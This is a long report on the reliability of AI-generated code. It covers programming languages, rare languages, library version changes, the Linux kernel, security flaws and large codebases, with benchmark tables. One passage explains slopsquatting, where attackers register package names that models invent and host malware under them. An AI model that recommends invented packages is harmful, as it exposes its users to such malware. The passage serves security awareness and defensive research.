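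Kusama and colleagues report that Python scored above the overall average, and C++ below it, in all 12 combinations of agent and model. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because every combination used the same 40 C++ tasks. If those tasks happen to be hard, C++ scores will be low in all 12. Of the two agents in the table, Claude Code scored slightly lower in Java than in C++, and Codex scored slightly lower in Go.

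C shares manual memory management and many build problems with C++, but Claude Code succeeded on 70% of the C tasks, well above its C++ score and above its own average. If low-level programming were the main difficulty, its C score should also have been low. C++ is a much larger language than C, so the C result doesn't rule out a language effect, but it makes the choice of projects a more plausible cause.

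The choice of agent software can change the success rate by more than any of these gaps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 2.5% of the C++ tasks with MSWE-agent and on 42.5% with MOpenHands. This 40-point difference is larger than Claude Code's gap between Python and C++.

### Project size and testing habits

Project size alone does not explain the differences between languages well. In the table, the C++ projects are the largest and have the longest test changes, and C++ scores are low. But the Go projects are among the smallest, and Go still scored below the overall average in all 12 combinations. The Python projects average 704,000 lines, yet Python has the highest score for Claude Code.

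The figure of 994,000 lines for C++ is also doubtful. Kusama and colleagues took their C++ tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, which lists the same five projects at between 36,000 and 230,000 lines each. The average, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 106,000 lines, which would make the C++ projects ordinary in size. The two teams must have counted different files, perhaps because one included test data or bundled libraries.

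The length of the test changes may explain the difference better, since Python has by far the shortest and C++ by far the longest. Among the six languages in between, though, longer test changes don't go with lower scores. When Kusama and colleagues grouped tasks by the length of the developers' tests, they also found that success was usually lower for the longest tests than for the shortest, but didn't fall steadily as the tests got longer.

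Some of the documented failures come from a single project's practices. Catch2, a C++ testing tool, is tested partly by running many tests together and comparing their combined output with a saved copy. An agent wrote four tests for a reported bug in Catch2, and all four failed before the fix and passed after it. But adding them changed the combined output, so an existing test failed and the attempt didn't count as a success. The same setup in a Python project would have caused the same failure.

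In another case, the language contributed to the failure. An agent working on the compiler for the Pony language wrote a correct test in C++, but in a later edit it accidentally defined an existing test a second time. C++ rejects the duplicate, so none of the tests could run. Python would normally let the second definition replace the first without an error, and the new test would still have worked. Multi-SWE-bench classifies the Pony compiler as a C project, so its language labels are only approximate.

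### Rebuilding whole programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much larger task. An agent gets a finished program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. Without internet access, it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include small command-line tools, the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, with a median of about 8,600 lines of code. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, compare the new program's behaviour with the original's.

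None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. On average, the models passed 38.5% of the tests for programs originally written in Rust, 38.4% for Go and 27.7% for C and C++.

These figures group the tasks by the language of the original program, so they don't measure how well the agents write Rust, Go or C++. The agents could use any language, and they chose the original's in only half of the runs. Across all runs, they wrote Python 36% of the time and C or C++ only 13% of the time. Some of the low scores for C and C++ therefore belong to programs that an agent wrote in Python.

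Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the complexity of the C and C++ programs, which include FFmpeg and the database DuckDB. Their other results support this. They rated each program's difficulty by its lines of code and number of outside libraries, and Opus 4.7 passed 74% of tests on the easy programs and 25% on the hard ones. This 49-point difference is more than four times the gap between C/C++ and Rust, so a moderately harder mix of C and C++ programs could account for the whole gap.

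In another experiment, Yang and colleagues required the agents to use a different language from the original. This tests the effect of language more fairly, because the programs stay the same and only the language of the new code changes. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models stayed about the same, so a language that suits one model may not suit another.

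The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of language. The agents still chose the replacement language, often Python. The rule also made it harder for models to reproduce source code they remembered from training. This was the main purpose of the experiment, and it could explain the drop for the Opus models. The improvement for the GPT models is harder to interpret. None of the originals is in Python, and GPT 5.4 had already written 79% of its programs in Python, so most of its work already met the new rule. Some of its improvement may be variation between runs.

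### A comparison that would isolate the language

The cleanest experiment would give an agent the same job in several languages, changing only the language. ProgramBench could be adapted for this, because its tests check only what a program does and work for any language. Researchers would assign the language instead of letting the agent choose, and the agent would rebuild each program in Python, Go, Rust and C++, with several attempts in each. They would then compare the four scores for each program before averaging, since a program as hard as FFmpeg would lower all four scores equally. Multi-LCB already uses this design for contest problems, where the strongest models did about as well in C++ as in Python.

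Rebuilding a program is still different from maintaining one. To compare languages on maintenance, researchers would need versions of a whole project in two languages, with the same structure, equally good tests and the same bug. They could translate a project, check that both versions behave identically, and then add the bug to both. If a model did the translation, its code might be unusually easy for models to work with, so experienced programmers would have to review or rewrite it.

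Some faults possible in one language have no equivalent in the other. A C++ function can keep using memory after the program has released it, whereas ordinary Rust code with that mistake won't compile. Leaving out such faults would make the comparison fairer but would also exclude one of the main ways a language can prevent bugs, so researchers would have to report those faults separately.

A team choosing between C++ and Rust for a new service needs this kind of experiment, because it wants to know what would change if it picked the other language. A team that already maintains a large C++ project only needs to know how often an agent will fail in that project, whether or not C++ is the cause. A benchmark made from similar C++ projects would be enough for that, if it had many more than 12 tasks.

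## Why is generated code less reliable in niche languages, libraries and domains?

The benchmarks so far mostly cover languages with plenty of public code, but many teams work in Fortran, with a library that only their company uses, or on a driver for one chip. Models tend to do worse on this kind of work, though the causes and remedies differ from case to case.

### Little public code to learn from

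A model learns a programming language mainly from examples, and some languages have far more of them than others. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, covers 619 languages, but ten of them supply over 90% of the code. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Java makes up 8.4% of the collection and Python 3.6%, compared with 0.35% for R, 0.10% for Julia and 0.07% for Fortran. Researchers call languages like R, Julia and Fortran **low-resource languages**, but people still depend on them in fields such as statistics and scientific computing.

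Rare languages are also short of material for a later stage of training, in which developers have a model write programs and reward it for those that pass tests. Each language needs its own problems and software for running the code, and experts who can prepare these are hard to find for rare languages.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues built Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, a benchmark for such languages, from 499 of LiveCodeBench's contest problems. Its tests work in any language, like those in Multi-LCB. The last row of the table shows five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with extra training in one language.

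| Pass@1 (%) | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22 | 26 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, extra training | 25 | 25 | 19 | 7 | 17 |

The models answered without reasoning first, which lowers all the scores. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12% in Fortran instead of 6%.

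The amount of public code doesn't explain the differences between these languages well. Julia and Fortran have similar shares of the Stack v2, but Qwen3-32B scored 26% in Julia and 1% in Fortran. Some of the failures may be due more to the contest problems than to the language. R, for instance, has several ways to read text input, only one of which works everywhere, so a model could use R's statistics functions correctly and still fail because its program can't read the input.

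The extra training used 5,369 other contest problems and no example solutions. For each problem, the model wrote 32 programs and got a reward only for those that passed every test. This raised Qwen3-8B's Fortran score from 0% to 17%, well above Claude Sonnet 4's, without any new human-written Fortran code. A shortage of human-written code is therefore less of an obstacle when a model can practise with a compiler and tests.

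Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning the language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had another model label the faults in a sample of OCaml programs written by the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. After training, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because more basic mistakes had been hiding them. The trained models still fail most of the problems.

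### From 21 million repositories to 400

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) compared a wider range of languages. They translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and ran each model ten times. The models had hardly seen two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, which are new general-purpose languages whose first stable versions came out after the training data for both models in the table ended.

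| | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-4o, pass@1 (%) | o3-mini, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78 | 89 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59 | 86 |
| R | 981,000 | 55 | 80 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65 | 69 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54 | 84 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52 | 73 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32 | 52 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1 | 0.2 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o scores 24 points lower in Haskell than in Python, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scores only 5 points lower. The training data for both models ends in October 2023, so more recent Haskell code can't explain the improvement. Reasoning seems to help a lot when a model was trained on a moderate amount of code in a language. It made no difference in Gleam and MoonBit, where the models hadn't learned the basic rules. Syntax errors accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in these two languages and up to 90%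 of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In the other languages except Java, the share was typically below 10%.

Putting information about the language in the prompt helped a little. With five similar functions as examples, GPT-4o's score on the much easier HumanEval problems in Gleam rose from 7.6% to 15.5%. Examples reduced syntax errors by about 15% on average, and extracts from the documentation reduced them by about 9%, perhaps because examples show the grammar more directly.

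Further training worked better. Giagnorio and colleagues trained open-weight models on nearly all the suitable public code they could find in the two languages, and scores on the hard problems rose to about 15%. This training works best on a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. When the researchers added that ability afterwards, by copying over the changes that instruction training had made to a related model, scores passed 25%, still far below o3-mini's 52% in Racket. A company with an in-house language could train a model the same way.

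None of these methods let a model compile its code and try again, as a coding agent would. Retrying should help most with syntax errors, because the compiler reports them, so an agent's scores in Gleam would probably be higher.

### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

A low score in a rare language can mean that the model doesn't know the language or that the language is hard to use. For Gleam and MoonBit, the model's lack of knowledge is the better explanation, because both languages are fairly conventional. For example, the body of a MoonBit function for the volume of a cube is `return l * l * l`, as it would be in Java.

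*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five "esoteric" languages, which are rare, deliberately strange and also hard for people. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. GPT-5.4 had up to five rounds of feedback from running its code, and it solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

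Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliarity, and they show that the models often couldn't write valid code at all in the rarest languages. But the scores don't follow the order of rarity. They counted 86 GitHub repositories for Befunge-98 and 125 for Whitespace, yet Befunge-98 has the highest scores and no model solved any problems in Whitespace. The design of the languages must matter too. The experiment is weak evidence about languages like Fortran, which are uncommon but designed to be usable.

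### Habits from similar languages

Models can apply what they learned from a popular language to a rare one that resembles it. In *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025), researchers trained an older code model further on either Java or Python, then tested it on Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript. The model improved in these languages, and the amount of improvement depended strongly on how closely each was related to the one used for training.

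The same resemblance can lead to mistakes. In R, `x[-1]` means everything except the first item, not the last item as in Python. If a model carries over the Python meaning and writes `sum(x[-1])` in R, the program runs and returns a plausible number, so the mistake could easily become an escaped bug.

The benefit a model gets from similar languages is easier to measure than the harm, because to count the mistakes carried over from another language, researchers would have to check whether each wrong line would have been right in that language. There is better evidence that models use libraries in ways that were correct in an older version but are wrong in a newer one.

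### Functions that changed between versions

A library is a collection of ready-made functions, and most programs depend on several. New versions add functions, remove some and change others. The scientific library SciPy, for example, dropped its `histogram` function in favor of the one in another library, NumPy. A model's training data mixes code written for many versions, usually without labels to identify them.

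*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. The models had to fill in missing function calls in real code, identify functions from a description and recall their parameters. The study measured the effect of library changes by comparing results for functions that had changed between versions with results for those that had stayed the same.

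| Average score (%) | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Stronger models have a smaller gap, but GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4. The gap was widest for the newest library versions, so a project that upgrades promptly is more likely to hit this kind of error than one that stays a few versions behind.

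Telling the model which version the project used made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the function improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points, which Cipollone and colleagues present as a benefit of documentation. But the description also told the model which function the code needed, so much of the gain may have come from a clearer task rather than better knowledge of the version.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested the effect of documentation more directly. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries made after their models' training data ended, and described the relevant change in each prompt. About a quarter of the generated programs did not reflect the change at all. Of the rest, only 42.6% ran. With the full documentation for the new function in the prompt, 66.4% ran. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code against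 the documentation added about 11 points. The 11 models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, and current models probably follow documentation better.

A coding agent can inspect the installed library and run the code it writes, which neither study allowed. It will usually notice when a function no longer exists, because the program crashes. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar function that still runs gives it no reason to look. For example, if a new version has changed a default setting, the old call may still run but give a different result.

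### Private libraries and GPU code

Many companies have internal libraries that no public model has been trained on. The obvious remedy is to put the documentation in the prompt. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works under ideal conditions by giving models the exact specification of every function they needed and nothing irrelevant.

The researchers used two recent public libraries as stand-ins for private ones. On 187 tasks for numba-cuda, which lets Python programs run calculations on a graphics processor, DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.0% without documentation and 39.0% with it. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 35.9% to 44.2%. The scores without documentation are fairly high because a model could solve some of the tasks in ordinary Python alone. On tasks for ndonnx, a library for working with arrays of numbers, documentation raised DeepSeek-V3's score from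 27.2% to 37.9%.

A model can fail even when it has the information it needs. In one case, the specification for ndonnx's `multiply` function required at least one input to be an ndonnx array, and the prompt also described the function that converts other data into such an array. The model called `multiply` on the raw input anyway, and the program crashed.

Extra training helped more than documentation. Zhang and colleagues had each model write practice tasks and solutions for the library, removed those that failed automatic checks, and trained the model on the rest. Scores rose by 14 to 32 points compared with no documentation. However, the untrained models in these experiments had only one attempt at each program. A crash like the one in `multiply` produces an error message with details of the problem, so an agent would have a good chance of fixing it.

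Some rules for using a library aren't in its documentation. *Learning from Execution* (2026) notes that a programmer also needs to know how functions work together and what restrictions apply to each. Its method, MemCoder, runs the generated code and turns the results into written guidelines for later tasks. A team could similarly write a short file of known pitfalls by hand for its agents to read before they start.

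GPU code also has to be fast, since speed is the reason to use a GPU, but the numba-cuda tests check only whether a program gives correct results. The Fortran and Julia scores are similarly limited as evidence about scientific software. They come from contest problems, which don't test whether a simulation stays accurate when rounding errors build up over millions of steps.

### Invented functions and packages

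Models sometimes use names that don't exist. For functions, this has become less common with each generation of GPT models, according to Cipollone and colleagues. Current models more often choose a real function that is wrong for the job. Unlike a call to an invented function, this mistake may not crash the program.

Packages that AI models invent are a security risk. A package is a library that a programmer can download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Trying to install a package that doesn't exist normally fails and does no harm. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and upload malware under them, a practice security researchers call slopsquatting.

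Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a 2024 experiment by Spracklen and colleagues with five newer models and almost 200,000 answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. In 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2%, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so the best models have barely improved. Open-weight models averaged 21.7% in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new experiment, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open-weight and commercial models appears to have closed.

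The rate was higher in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%) for all five models. Python is about as well represented in public code as any language, so a lack of Python examples can't be the main cause here. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have a different name from the module a program imports. Correcting this and checking names against the live registries lowered the rates by about a fifth.

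All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' tools. Such attacks still seem to be rare, since only about 1% of the invented names gained a real package within six months. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, and someone registered another with malware after the experiment. Checking that a package exists therefore does not show that it is safe to install.

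### Rules that are not in the code: the Linux kernel

The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is public and very large, so models have had plenty of it to learn from. But whether a change is correct can depend on facts that don't appear anywhere near the code being changed.

Suppose a patch, as kernel developers call a proposed change, makes a driver function reserve some memory. The kernel's usual way of doing this may pause until memory becomes free. If the function's caller holds a spinlock, which other processors wait for in a tight loop, a pause at that point can freeze the machine. The function itself gives no sign of this. The patch compiles, and since memory is usually available, it will probably work in testing. A good search of the project could find the caller. (Finding the right files in a big project is a problem of its own.)

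Searching wouldn't help with facts about the hardware. For example, a chip might need ten milliseconds to recover after a reset, a requirement documented only in its manual. A model tidying up the driver could remove the code for this delay because it seems to do nothing. A person without the manual or the chip could make the same mistake, and more training on public code wouldn't solve the problem.

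Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said in a March 2026 interview that he had given an AI tool "a really stupid prompt" and it returned 60 problems with a fix for each. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) quotes the interview. By his account, about two-thirds of the patches were right but needed cleanup and better descriptions, and the other third were wrong but pointed to "a relatively real problem".

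This is one expert's estimate for a single batch. He also said the tools were already useful for "simple little error conditions", such as a missing check for a failed operation. A reader can often judge these errors from the code in view, so the success rate could well be lower for patches that depend on locks or hardware.

In August, Kroah-Hartman barred AI-assisted patches from the Linux kernel's staging drivers. He exempted only patches for security bugs "that you can prove actually fix something" by testing on the hardware that the driver controls (gregkh, 2026). In the full announcement, quoted in Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*, he wrote that the tools were very good at finding suspected security issues, but that a third or more of their output was "flat out wrong or harmful".

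The ban is weak evidence that AI patches are bad in general. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* explains that the staging area exists mainly to give newcomers simple tasks to learn from, and that using AI to do them defeats that purpose. The rest of the kernel still accepts AI-assisted work. The exception is stronger evidence about reliability, because it requires the only test that can reveal a mistake about the hardware.

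### Security flaws that ordinary tests miss

Security is another area where code can do everything the programmer asked and still be wrong. For example, a model might write a function that shows customers' comments on a shop's website. A test that posts "Great shoes" and checks that it appears on the page will pass. But if the function inserts comments into the page unchanged, an attacker can post a comment containing a program, which then runs in the browser of everyone who views the page. Tests will miss this flaw, called cross-site scripting, unless somebody thinks to include such a comment.

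The security company Veracode regularly tests models on 80 short coding tasks, covering four languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task can be completed safely or unsafely, and the prompts don't mention security. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports the July 2026 results. Nearly all the code compiled, but models avoided the flaw in only 56% of tasks on average, about the same as a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Across all models, the rate was 63% in Python and 30% in Java.

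Veracode's 2026 announcement gives no figures for JavaScript or C#. In 2025, Veracode reported failure rates of 38% to 45% for Python, JavaScript and C#, and over 70% for Java. Veracode describes Java as the only language with a clear upward trend, but the increase in its pass rate, from under 30% to 30%, could be very small.

Java scores low even though it makes up more than twice as much of the Stack v2 as Python, so rarity can't explain its score. Having more examples doesn't help if many are unsafe. Gao and colleagues note that the public code used for training contains known security flaws, and a model that writes typical code will reproduce some of them.

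The kind of flaw matters even more than the language. In Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), models avoided cross-site scripting in only 15% of the relevant tasks. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026), a blog post about the same results, lists avoidance rates of 12% for log injection and about 83% for SQL injection. Log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, and SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a database. One likely reason for the gap is that most tutorials show the standard remedy for SQL injection. To prevent the other two flaws, a programmer has to know which data came from outside and where it will end up, and a short piece of code may not show either.

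Veracode sells security testing, including tools for checking AI-generated code, so it benefits from alarming results. It also used its own scanner to decide which code was unsafe, and scanners can raise false alarms. If the 80 tasks are spread evenly, each language has only 20, and one task that every model fails would lower that language's score by five points. Veracode also reports averages of 51% to 53% for small, medium and large models, all below its overall average of 56%, so the figures must cover different sets of models or tests.

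Academic research supports the general finding, though not the exact numbers. Gao and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the code from an early version of GitHub Copilot contained vulnerabilities. That is close to the 44% in Veracode's tests, but the models and tasks differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Neither figure applies to all AI-written code, because most code doesn't handle passwords, databases or text from strangers.

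Veracode tested models without the scanners, instructions and reviewers that a careful team would add. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better than those that don't (56% compared with 51%), while models built for coding did no better than general ones.

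## Why does a large codebase make good suggestions harder?

A model working in a rare language lacks knowledge it could have picked up in training, but in a large project it can know the language perfectly and still miss a function or rule that a change depends on, because it hasn't seen that code. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so half a million lines are about five million, more than most models can take in at once. The coding tool therefore has to select a small part of the project for the model to read.

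### How a tool chooses what the model sees

A completion tool has a fraction of a second to respond, so it uses context that is quick to collect: the code before and after the cursor and, in many tools, extracts from other files open in the editor. This works well when the programmer has the relevant files open, but someone new to the project might not.

Chat tools can search the whole project. Text search finds every file that contains an exact word. It is fast and always up to date, but the tool has to guess a word that the relevant code contains. Search by meaning doesn't need an exact word. The tool cuts the project into pieces and uses a second model to turn each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pieces about similar things get similar numbers. It does the same with the programmer's request and picks the pieces that match most closely. A request to "let customers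 leave their plan" can then find a function called `cancelSubscription`. But the search may miss a helper function that the new code also needs if that function has no obvious connection to the request.

Some tools give the model a map of the project, which lists its functions and classes with their parameters but leaves out the code inside them. A map of several hundred functions takes up no more room than the full code of a few long ones. In a large project even the map is too long, so the tool may keep only the definitions that other code uses most.

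A coding agent explores the project itself. It searches for a word, opens a file, finds an unfamiliar function, looks that up, and continues until it starts writing code. This lets it recover from a bad first search, but it can still miss a file that isn't mentioned in anything it has read.

### A function that compiles and is wrong

Suppose a company runs late-night bars. A sale at 00:40 on Saturday counts towards Friday's takings, because it belongs to Friday's shift. The company's software has a class called `TradingDay`, in a folder of date functions, with a helper for this:

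```java
static LocalDate of(LocalDateTime time) {
    return time.minusHours(5).toLocalDate();
}
```

A programmer asks for a function that adds up the sales for each day, and the tool produces this:

```java
static Map<LocalDate, Integer> salesByDay(List<Sale> sales) {
    Map<LocalDate, Integer> totals = new TreeMap<>();
    for (Sale s : sales) {
        totals.merge(s.time().toLocalDate(), s.cents(), Integer::sum);
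    }
    return totals;
}
```

The loop should have used `TradingDay.of(s.time())` instead of `s.time().toLocalDate()`. Both return an ordinary date, so the compiler accepts either. A test with sales at eight in the evening passes. The daily totals still add up to the right amount, so the report looks plausible, but Friday's takings from after midnight appear under Saturday.

A completion tool would see the helper only if the programmer had its file open. A text search for "sale" would miss it because the word doesn't appear there, and a search by meaning would probably rank it below dozens of snippets about sales reports. A map of definitions would do better if it included `TradingDay`, because the name is a good clue. An agent would have a good chance of finding the helper by opening an existing sales report that calls it. But if it opened the tax report, which correctly uses calendar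 dates, it would copy the wrong pattern, since nobody has written down which reports use which kind of day.

The team could have prevented this mistake by defining a separate type for trading days and making its sales reports accept only that type. The tool's version would then have failed to compile.

### When the right file is in view

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 212 real changes from eight C projects, each to a single function. The models didn't have to search for the code to change, because they were given the whole file, the function's name and the developers' own description of the change. Bug fixes had a median length of 4 lines and new features 15. The researchers checked every result by hand. GPT-4o got 69 of the 212 right, or 33%, and two smaller models that ran on a laptop did worse.

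Some mistakes contradicted code in the model's input. One task described a function that returned the wrong element instead of the one at index `p`. The fix was to replace `index` with `p` in one line. GPT-4o instead changed how `p` was calculated and used a nonexistent field, `head`, although its input listed the structure's real fields.

GPT-4o failed more often on longer files. The files averaged 1,317 lines when its answers were correct and 4,972 when they were wrong. The functions it changed correctly averaged 50 lines, and the others 106. Models may lose accuracy in long inputs, but the projects with the longest files, the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, are also specialised and difficult, which could explain some of the failures. Half of the wolfSSL files in the study have about 24,000 lines or more, which is probably too long for GPT-4o to read at once, so it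 may not have seen the whole file.

A comparison within one project avoids most of this problem. In FFmpeg, GPT-4o made 6 of 37 changes correctly in the shorter files (16%) and 4 of 38 in the longer ones (11%). It did better on the shorter files, as expected, but two more correct changes in the longer files would make the rates about equal. Most of the large gap between the averages therefore seems to come from differences between projects, and file length alone may matter much less.

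The models also had only one attempt and no compiler. An agent would probably fix the missing field, but it would have more trouble with the wrong value of `p`, because that code still compiles.

### Changes spread over many files

Most repository benchmarks involve small, local changes. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers' fixes touched an average of 1.3 files per task in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual therefore mainly reflects changes to one file. The average in Multi-SWE-bench is 4.9 files, which may be another reason why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so much worse there.

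*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes. Its 170 tasks are refactorings from 70 projects in seven languages. The projects' developers changed an average of 11.5 files and 262 lines per task, not counting tests. The researchers started with 29,782 commits, dropped those that were too simple, rewrote the descriptions to specify exactly what should change, and removed tests that would reject a valid solution or check something the description didn't mention. The table shows results with two agents. A step is one action, such as opening a file or running a command.

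| | Solved with mini-swe-agent (%) | Average steps | Solved with OpenHands (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8 | 25 | 41.2 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 100 | 38.8 | 118 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9 | 109 | 36.5 | 114 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6 | 155 | 36.5 | 141 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5 | 85 | 32.9 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5 | 58 | 19.4 | 51 |

GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified, about twice its best result here. But the benchmarks differ in more than the number of files. Shi and colleagues selected difficult tasks and used commits from 2025 or later, which models were less likely to have memorised. The models they tested are no longer the newest. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, scored 48.57 on a different refactoring benchmark by the data company Scale Labs.

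The agents' changes were often incomplete. Nine in ten of the developers' changes involved up to about 20 files, compared with up to about 10 for the two models that Shi and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The agents often edited the central files correctly but stopped before updating all the code that depended on them. This suggests that agents have less trouble finding the right place to start than completing a change. GPT-5.2 may have stopped too soon when used with mini-swe-agent, as it took only 25 steps.

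One of the tasks comes from NASA's F Prime, a framework for spacecraft software. The developers switched 244 files, including tests, to a new shared header and added only 591 lines. Each edit was small, and the difficulty was making all of them consistently.

A compiler catches many of these omissions. If an agent renames a function and misses a caller, the program won't build in Java or Rust. But the compiler can't help when a function's behaviour changes and its name stays the same. Suppose one bar starts serving breakfast at half past four, and a programmer asks an agent to count those sales towards the new day. Changing `minusHours(5)` to `minusHours(4)` in `TradingDay` fixes the report. But if the payroll code uses the same helper to assign shifts, the change also puts some staff hours on the wrong day. An agent therefore has more to check before changing a function that is called in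 many places.

In SWE-Bench ProMax, Python scores were below the overall score in 10 of the 12 combinations of agent and model, and C had the highest score in 11. This reverses the usual order and supports the view that Python's lead in other repository benchmarks is due in large part to the choice of tasks. However, SWE-Bench ProMax has only 29 Python tasks and 20 C tasks.

Clearer instructions can remove some of the difficulty. In *RefactorBench* (2025), a set of 100 multi-file Python tasks, an agent using GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks when given short instructions and 31% when given more descriptive ones.

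### Rules that nobody wrote down

Developers who know a project well remember much of this information. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. According to METR, one likely reason for the slowdown was that the model lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project, such as which odd old cases the code still had to support. The trial measured time, not bugs, but a model without this information can easily delete a line that handles one of those cases.

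The 19% slowdown is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a second trial in which tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they especially wanted to use it for.

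Writing down some of the missing knowledge seems to help. The developers of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, used GitHub's coding agent for ten months on the platform's core code, which Microsoft puts at millions of lines. The agent opened 878 pull requests, of which 535 were merged, and its success rate was 67.9%, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team added setup instructions for the agent, though better models may account for part of the increase. The rate counts a merged change as a success, so it doesn't measure how many bugs got through.

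All these projects are public, so a model may have learned some of their conventions in training, which it can't have done for a company's private code. To test this, *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, includes some from companies' private code. When the benchmark came out in 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks but only 15% of the private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 went from about 23% to 18%. The private tasks may be harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

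Chong and colleagues studied the same question within a single project, FFmpeg. GPT-4o correctly made 7 of 45 changes (16%) dating from before its training data ended and 3 of 30 (10%) from after. They call this drop concerning, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

### Copying faults from nearby code

The code that a tool does show the model can also cause bugs. A model continues the code it is given, so a fault near the cursor may reappear in the new code. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Comment Traps* (2026) with commented-out code, which programmers have disabled by turning it into a comment. Such code never runs, so it can't cause a bug by itself. About 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects on GitHub contained some.

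The researchers used a scanner called CodeQL to find 1,000 faulty passages in real Python files. They cut out each passage and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor, another AI code editor, fill the gap, using two models in each tool. In one version of the file, they removed the passage entirely. In the others, they put it back as a comment, at one of 11 positions between eight lines above the gap and three lines below it. They then scanned the new code to see whether the original fault had returned.

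| Completions with the original fault, out of 1,000 | No comment | Faulty comment, average of 11 positions | Faulty comment one line below | One line below, with an instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 483 | 567 | 471 |
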